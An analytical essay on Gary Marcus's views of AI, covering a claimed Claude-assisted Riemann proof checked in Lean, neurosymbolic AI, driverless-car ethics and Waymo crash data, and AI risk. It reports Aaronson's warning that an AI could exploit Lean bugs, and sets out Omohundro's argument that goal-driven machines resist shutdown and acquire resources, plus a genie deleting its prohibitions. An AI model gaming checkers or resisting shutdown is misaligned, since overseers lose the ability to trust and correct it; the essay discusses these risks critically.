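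Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people were misreading it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months. Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone, and that a system that needed such a guide was not AGI. The work also relied on Lean, which he classes as symbolic AI, and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built up over years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat that led to little else.

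Alpöge himself gives Claude a larger role. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the work to the right starting point by analogy with a simpler problem, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge also credits Claude with a step he expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Good AI mathematics doesn't always need months of guidance, either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. When those results appeared, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. His complaint was reasonable, and the missing information limits what anyone can conclude from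 the 377 successes. Still, those successes make it hard to treat the human guide as essential.

Two of Marcus's smaller points already look mistaken. He wrote that the proof ran to 250,000 pages, a figure he took from Alpöge. Landymore's (2026) *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Marcus also had not heard of any new techniques in the proof, though Alpöge's announcement describes some. The Deep Blue comparison is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people also use for writing and programming.

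Marcus's point about checking is stronger, and his opponents partly share it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky includes AI research in that category, which is why the result alarms him. Marcus thinks formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else. They disagree about how much other work resembles mathematics. Software does in part, because a programmer can run a program to see whether it passes its tests, but people may need years to learn whether a business strategy was right.

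The proof bears on whether AI can generalize outside its training data. Claude's training data can't have contained a proof of the hypothesis if nobody had one. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Claude had presumably read much of that. So the ideas in the proof were probably familiar to Claude, but the way it combined them was new. The networks in Marcus's 1990s experiments were far from being able to do this, even if Claude had Lean to reject its mistakes.

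### How reliable the models are

A system that solves a very hard problem once is not necessarily reliable. In his 2025 defense, Marcus collected cases in which Deep Research and similar tools made errors. A much-discussed Deep Research paper on tariffs apparently contained invented numbers. Colin Fraser's experiments turned up mistakes about which teams athletes had played for at different times. Derek Lowe, writing in Science, found parts of the output impressive, but the errors were written as confidently as the rest, so a reader had to know the subject already to notice them. These cases date from early 2025, and newer models may well avoid these particular mistakes, as o1 avoided the ones Marcus had reported before. Lowe's complaint would still apply to a model that made fewer errors, because readers who rarely see mistakes are less likely to check for them.

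The models can also be poor judges of their own abilities. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude put the chance of an effort like Alpöge's succeeding within 40 days at 0.05 percent, and called any estimate above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". (Human forecasters did poorly as well. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to 2035.)

Aaronson noted on November 20 that mathematicians had not had to retract any AI result certified by the proof checker Lean, while several uncertified results had failed. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not match the written proof. A Lean check therefore does not show whether an accompanying written explanation is sound. Aaronson warns that past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs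 of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit such flaws.

### What counts as a hybrid

If a language model is much more trustworthy with a proof checker, the combination could count as a triumph for deep learning or as the hybrid that Marcus had been asking for. By April 2026, Marcus had taken the second view of such combinations in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. The advance was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a language model write and run software. Near the center of its leaked source code was a 3,167-line piece of ordinary programming with 486 branch points, made up largely of if-then rules. Marcus concluded that Claude Code was neurosymbolic and that its success was a "massive vindication" of his views. He added that whenever a model calls on code, symbolic AI does an important part of the work.

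This definition is too generous. All software contains if-then rules, and a commenter on the post noted that generative AI had been wrapped almost from the start in symbolic code, such as the simple text matching that screened GPT-3's output. The leaked code shows that Anthropic wrote a program around its model, but not that the program, rather than the model, made the tool good.

It helps to look at what the symbolic part does in each of the systems that Marcus counts on his side:

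| System | Symbolic part | Neural network's part |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Searches a tree of possible moves | Judges how promising the positions are |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Rules that mark some answers right or wrong during training | Produces the answers |
| Claude Code | A fixed program that runs the model and its tools | Writes the software |
| The Riemann proof | Lean checks the steps, and Mathlib supplies known theorems | Develops the argument with Alpöge and writes it in Lean |

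AlphaGo relies heavily on symbolic search to choose its moves. In the Riemann proof, Lean enforced correctness, while the main ideas came from Alpöge and a neural network. The network manipulated symbols fluently in a formal language, which is roughly what Bengio, LeCun and Hinton hoped networks would learn to do. They could fairly argue that using Lean doesn't necessarily make a model a hybrid, just as it doesn't make a mathematician one. Marcus could fairly reply that nobody would have believed 17 million lines from a language model without a symbolic system to check them.

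Both answers are reasonable, so the label settles little. Experiments that remove the symbolic parts would be more informative. It would count against Marcus if a language model trained and run without code execution or a proof checker gave dependable answers to problems unlike those it had seen. It would also count against him if the methods that worked in mathematics soon worked as well in fields where formal checking is impossible. He allowed for the second possibility in October, when he wrote that OpenAI's system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or might have "no generality whatsoever" outside domains where answers can be verified.

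The deep learning researchers' case would be weaker if several more generations of models stayed erratic wherever no checker was available, while systems with explicit knowledge and rules did better on the same tasks. The 2021 NetHack contest produced a result of this kind, but it covered only one game. Marcus says that Claude Code fulfills only the first of the four parts of his 2020 plan, and he predicts that the other three, which concern knowledge, reasoning and internal models of the world, will follow. If AI becomes trustworthy without anyone building those in, he will have been wrong about what it needed.

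## Machine ethics, driverless cars and the threat from AI

Marcus complained that people couldn't rely on deep learning. But he began "Moral Machines", from the same month, by predicting that within two or three decades automated cars would be so much safer than human drivers that driving your own car might be illegal. Even if it were legal, he thought it would be immoral because of the danger to other people.

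### The school bus

In the blog post *Can machines be programmed to make moral judgments?*, Singham (2012) quotes the forecast and the example that people remember. A car is crossing a bridge at fifty miles per hour when a school bus carrying forty children strays into its path. The car can swerve, perhaps killing its owner, or keep going and put the children at risk. With only milliseconds to choose, "the computer will have to make the call." Boing Boing's *Google’s driver-less cars and robot morality* quotes Marcus's conclusion that it would "no longer be optional for machines to have ethical systems."

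Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act on sound moral principles, was a tiny field in 2012. Its best-known proposal, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, came from fiction. The laws forbid a robot to harm people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. According to Singham, Marcus objected that any such rules can end in disaster if a machine applies them without thinking.

The essay also dealt with robot soldiers, which the technology writer Nicholas Carr discussed in *Moral code* (2012). The Pentagon had just issued a directive calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when autonomous weapons use force. Carr imagined a robot rifleman that sees a man acting suspiciously as a vehicle carrying a dozen soldiers approaches. The robot calculates a 68 percent chance that the man is about to set off a bomb and a 32 percent chance that he is an innocent civilian. Holding fire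 would lead to an average of about eight soldiers' deaths (0.68 × 12), while shooting would lead to an average of 0.32 innocent deaths, so simple arithmetic favors shooting. Many people would still refuse to let a machine kill on those odds, but Carr pointed out that requiring human approval is also a moral choice, and in this case it might lead to twelve deaths.

One of Carr's readers, Seth Finkelstein, replied that none of this was new. Engineers, regulators and courts had long argued over how hard an airbag should inflate, since airbags save many people but injure a few. Carr answered that those older decisions were based on averages, while a robot would judge each particular case. The difference seems smaller than he suggests, because a programmer still has to write a policy in advance for a class of cases, even if the car's sensors detect which case it is in.

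### A genie that does what it is told

Marcus warned that almost any easy solution leads to "a genie that's given us what we've asked for" instead of what we really want. The line appears in the forum post *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*. "SI" is the Singularity Institute, a small Californian organization that worried about superhuman AI. Its paper was *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2011), by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who later retitled it *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012).

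Muehlhauser and Helm ask what would happen if an unstoppable genie demanded a set of moral principles and then enforced them throughout the universe forever. They give this "Golem Genie" two properties. Superpower means that it achieves its goals by methods nobody expected, and literalness means that it acts on the exact wording of a rule without the common sense a person would bring to it. They then try out some rules:

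- **Maximize pleasure.** The genie might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one ecstatic experience.
- **Minimize suffering.** It could painlessly kill everyone, since nobody would be left to suffer.
- **Satisfy people's desires.** Desires conflict, so it might find it easier to rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground.
- **Do not harm humans.** Somebody must define "harm", and a definition based on pain runs into the same trouble as the rule about pleasure.

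Muehlhauser and Helm argue that adding a list of prohibitions wouldn't help either, because a machine pursuing a separate goal would treat the prohibitions as obstacles and try to delete them, or build another machine without them.

They also reject teaching by example, for a reason close to Marcus's own. They retell an old AI story, which may be a legend, about an army network that learned to spot tanks in photographs of a forest but failed on new pictures. The tanks had been photographed on sunny days and the empty forest on cloudy ones, so the network had learned to detect shadows. A machine that learned ethics from cases could go wrong in the same way, by picking up a pattern that happens to fit the examples.

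Their own suggestion was to aim for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. They admitted they couldn't say whose values to start from, how to extrapolate them, or whether different people's values would converge.

In the school bus case, the outcomes are clear but people disagree about which is better. The genie raises a different problem, because people may agree about what they want and still fail to state it correctly. That failure is catastrophic only if the machine is too powerful for anyone to correct afterward. A car company that writes a bad rule can see the accidents and change the software.

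### Designers, lawyers and consumers

John Pavlus replied to Marcus in MIT Technology Review, and Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction* reprints Pavlus's main point. He thought the real problems of driverless cars were "practical issues of product and interface design", within the usual limits of politics and economics. He expected designers, lawyers and consumers, rather than philosophers and academics, to decide what counted as a moral machine.

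*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) later reported six online surveys of American consumers. In the first, 76 percent of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many pedestrians it would save. In the second survey, only 23 percent favored it when it would save one.

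People wanted others to own cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but they were reluctant to buy one themselves. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. A government could require the second kind for everyone, but in the last survey the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 without such a rule to 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the rule might increase deaths overall by delaying the adoption of cars that would prevent most ordinary accidents.

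These answers support Pavlus on consumers, although the questions were hypothetical and the respondents, who earned 25 cents for taking part, had probably never ridden in a driverless car. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, found that lawyers' influence goes beyond enforcement. More people called the passenger's sacrifice morally required when Huang told them that the law required cars to minimize casualties without favoritism, so opposition to such a law might soften once it was in force.

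### Forty million decisions

The same three researchers joined a larger team to put the question to people around the world. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed and asked who should die. Visitors judged 13 dilemmas at a time. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Its name echoes Marcus's title, but Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had already used the phrase for a book in 2008.

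Varying everything at once let the team separate the effect of each feature. For age, the measure was:

effect = (chance of being spared if young) − (chance of being spared if old) = 0.49

One group always survives. Averaged over all the other features, visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. The other strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and saving more lives.

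A German ethics commission issued official guidelines in 2017 that put human life above animal life, as the public did, but prohibited any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that declines to favor children should expect an outcry the first time a driverless car kills children, though they don't say that governments should follow the public.

The preferences also varied by region. Grouping 130 countries by their answers produced three clusters, which the team labeled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was strongest in the Southern cluster, made up largely of Latin America and countries with French influence. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more between rich and poor victims. Such findings are a good reason not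 to turn majority opinion directly into software, since it can reflect a society's prejudices.

The participants chose to visit the site, and the team acknowledges that they may not represent the population of any country. The scenarios were also unrealistic because there was never any uncertainty about who was in front of the car or who would die.

### Whether the dilemmas arise

Within days of Marcus's essay, several commenters on Boing Boing raised a simpler objection, that the car should just brake. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall later defended this view in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019). The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one. Davnall argues that a car, unlike the person in the thought experiment, can't know the outcomes, and that the physics of tires always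 makes braking in a straight line the least risky choice.

A tire has limited grip, and grip used for turning is not available for braking. Marcus's car is traveling at 50 miles per hour, or about 22 meters per second. Braking on a dry road, it might slow by 7 meters per second every second and stop in about 36 meters. If the bus appears 25 meters ahead, the car still hits it, but at about 27 miles per hour and with 70 percent of its energy gone. A car that swerves loses some of that braking and may hit something else at a higher speed.

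*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) argues that such cases are too contrived to be of practical use. The survey results also appear fragile. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023), Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues found that people's answers changed when they faced time pressure and had options beyond the usual two.

Awad and colleagues anticipated the objection that these dilemmas are rare, and answered that somebody still has to decide beforehand what the car will do. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also rejects what he calls the "Not Going to Happen" argument. But rarity does affect how much attention the question deserves. The better defense is that cars distribute risk all the time, even when they don't crash. A car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to oncoming traffic,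 and its programmers have made a moral decision about that whether or not they realized it. Marcus was right that the cars would need principles for such decisions, but his example directed attention to an unusual case.

### The cars in 2026

By June 2026 the driverless taxis of Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes their crash rates alongside estimates for average human drivers on similar streets in the same cities:

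| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. The largest improvement in injury crashes came at intersections, with 15 collisions between vehicles instead of 404. This improvement came from ordinary good driving, such as watching in every direction and obeying signals.

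Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that the government requires, and it releases the data so that others can repeat the work. The human figures depend on police records, which miss many minor accidents, and Waymo corrects for this only in the "any injury" row. The average human driver is also a lower standard than a sober and careful one. Deaths are so rare per mile that even 271 million miles give only a rough estimate of the death rate.

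Waymo has had trouble with school buses, though not the kind Marcus imagined. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) explains that some had slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then driven past it. Waymo had recalled the software to fix this, but most of the incidents happened after it said the fix was complete. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…*, the company's recall filing listed no collisions.

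Every driver knows that a car should wait for a stopped school bus, and nobody disputes it. The software failed to apply this rule, and a theory of whose life counts for more would not have helped. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021) recommends testing for this kind of competence as part of a car's exam on the rules of the road.

The deadline for Marcus's forecast falls between 2032 and 2042. The safety gap he predicted already exists in the five American metropolitan areas that Waymo's figures cover. The legal change he predicted looks much further off, since people are still allowed to drive their own cars and regulators are using their recall powers on automated ones. His moral claim is harder to judge, because calling driving immoral is difficult where people have no safer way to get around. Robotaxis also change the problem that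 Bonnefon and colleagues found. Passengers who hail a car don't choose its programming, so companies and regulators have more say over it than consumers do.

### Marcus on the dangers of AI

A single car can do only so much damage. "Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence", which Marcus published in October 2013, discussed machines without that limit. He wrote that the only real difference between enthusiasts and skeptics was about timing. Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI in less than two decades, and Marcus thought it would take at least twice as long, because researchers had made so little progress on common sense.

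The occasion was James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, which relies on an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Suppose a machine always chooses the plan that best serves its goal. Anything it can do with few resources it can also do with more, so:

best result with more resources ≥ best result with fewer resources

So even a machine without malice has a reason to acquire resources, whatever its goal is, and a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal if it isn't running. Omohundro's example was a chess robot that might want to build a spaceship.

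The two sides of the inequality can be equal, which leaves the argument open to challenge. A robot that only has to win one game may gain nothing from a spaceship, and acquiring one takes resources. The argument is strongest for machines that have open-ended goals and search for the best possible plan, but engineers may be able to build capable machines without either feature. Marcus treated the threat as a risk that nobody could simply dismiss, and the argument supports roughly that conclusion.

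In late 2014 Marcus told Wall Street Journal readers not to panic. Nelson (2014), in *Maybe it is time to fear the robots*, quotes him as saying that superintelligent machines "won't be arriving soon". But Marcus added that computers could do damage without being superintelligent, as in a stock market flash crash, and that there was "absolutely no way, so far, of predicting or regulating what comes next." In 2018 he remarked that apocalyptic fears about AI still seemed like science fiction.

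By 2023 Marcus was asking for regulation, and he testified about AI before the US Senate. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he recalls leaving optimistic because the senators seemed to want to act. He writes that more than three years later, nothing substantial had come to a vote.

That post, from September 9, 2026, calls for a public boycott. The immediate cause was a statement by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for solving the problem. Marcus thinks people are too resilient and widely spread to be wiped out, and would fight back. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he writes, using the field's slang for the probability of disaster. He does fear other catastrophes, including AI-made pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and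 attacks on infrastructure. He wants a pause until companies can show that their systems are trustworthy, but opposes a permanent ban.

His reason for doubting extinction is fairly weak. Being spread across the planet protects people from local disasters, but less clearly from an engineered disease or an opponent that plans ahead. His reason also doesn't answer Omohundro's argument, which concerns machines more capable than any Marcus was discussing in 2026.

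He kept up the campaign through the autumn. In *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026), he rejected both the industry's reassurances and Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he objected to holding companies liable for damage instead of regulating them. He wanted both, arguing that liability is pointless without rules suited to the technology. When technology executives met President Trump on September 29, Marcus argued on television that self-regulation was not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026).

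### Unintelligent but dangerous

Marcus's critics sometimes find it odd that a man who belittles AI should also be afraid of it. He answers that the machines are not "too smart" but too unreliable, and that people are giving them too much power. This is consistent, because the harm a system does depends on how much it controls and how often it fails:

expected harm = number of actions × chance of a serious error × damage per error

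Suppose an AI agent makes one serious mistake in 10,000 actions. It will look excellent in a demonstration, but at a million actions a day it will make 100 such mistakes. If its makers cut the error rate to a tenth and customers give it a hundred times as much to do, the harm grows tenfold.

Some of the dangers on his list, though, come from what the models can do rather than from their unreliability. Someone who wants to make a pathogen or break into a power grid needs correct help. An attacker can try repeatedly, so a tool that works one time in ten may be good enough, but a more reliable one would be more dangerous. For these threats to be real, Marcus has to grant that the models are quite capable.

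His proposed remedy has a related problem. He wants AI that follows instructions "reliably and consistently", and says that classical, deterministic programs do this without getting people into trouble. His own example from 2014 suggests otherwise, since the trading programs involved in a flash crash can each follow their instructions and still cause chaos together. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie is so dangerous because it is perfectly reliable. Predictable software is easier to test and correct, which is an advantage for something as limited as a car, but somebody would still have to work out what to tell a much more powerful machine to do.
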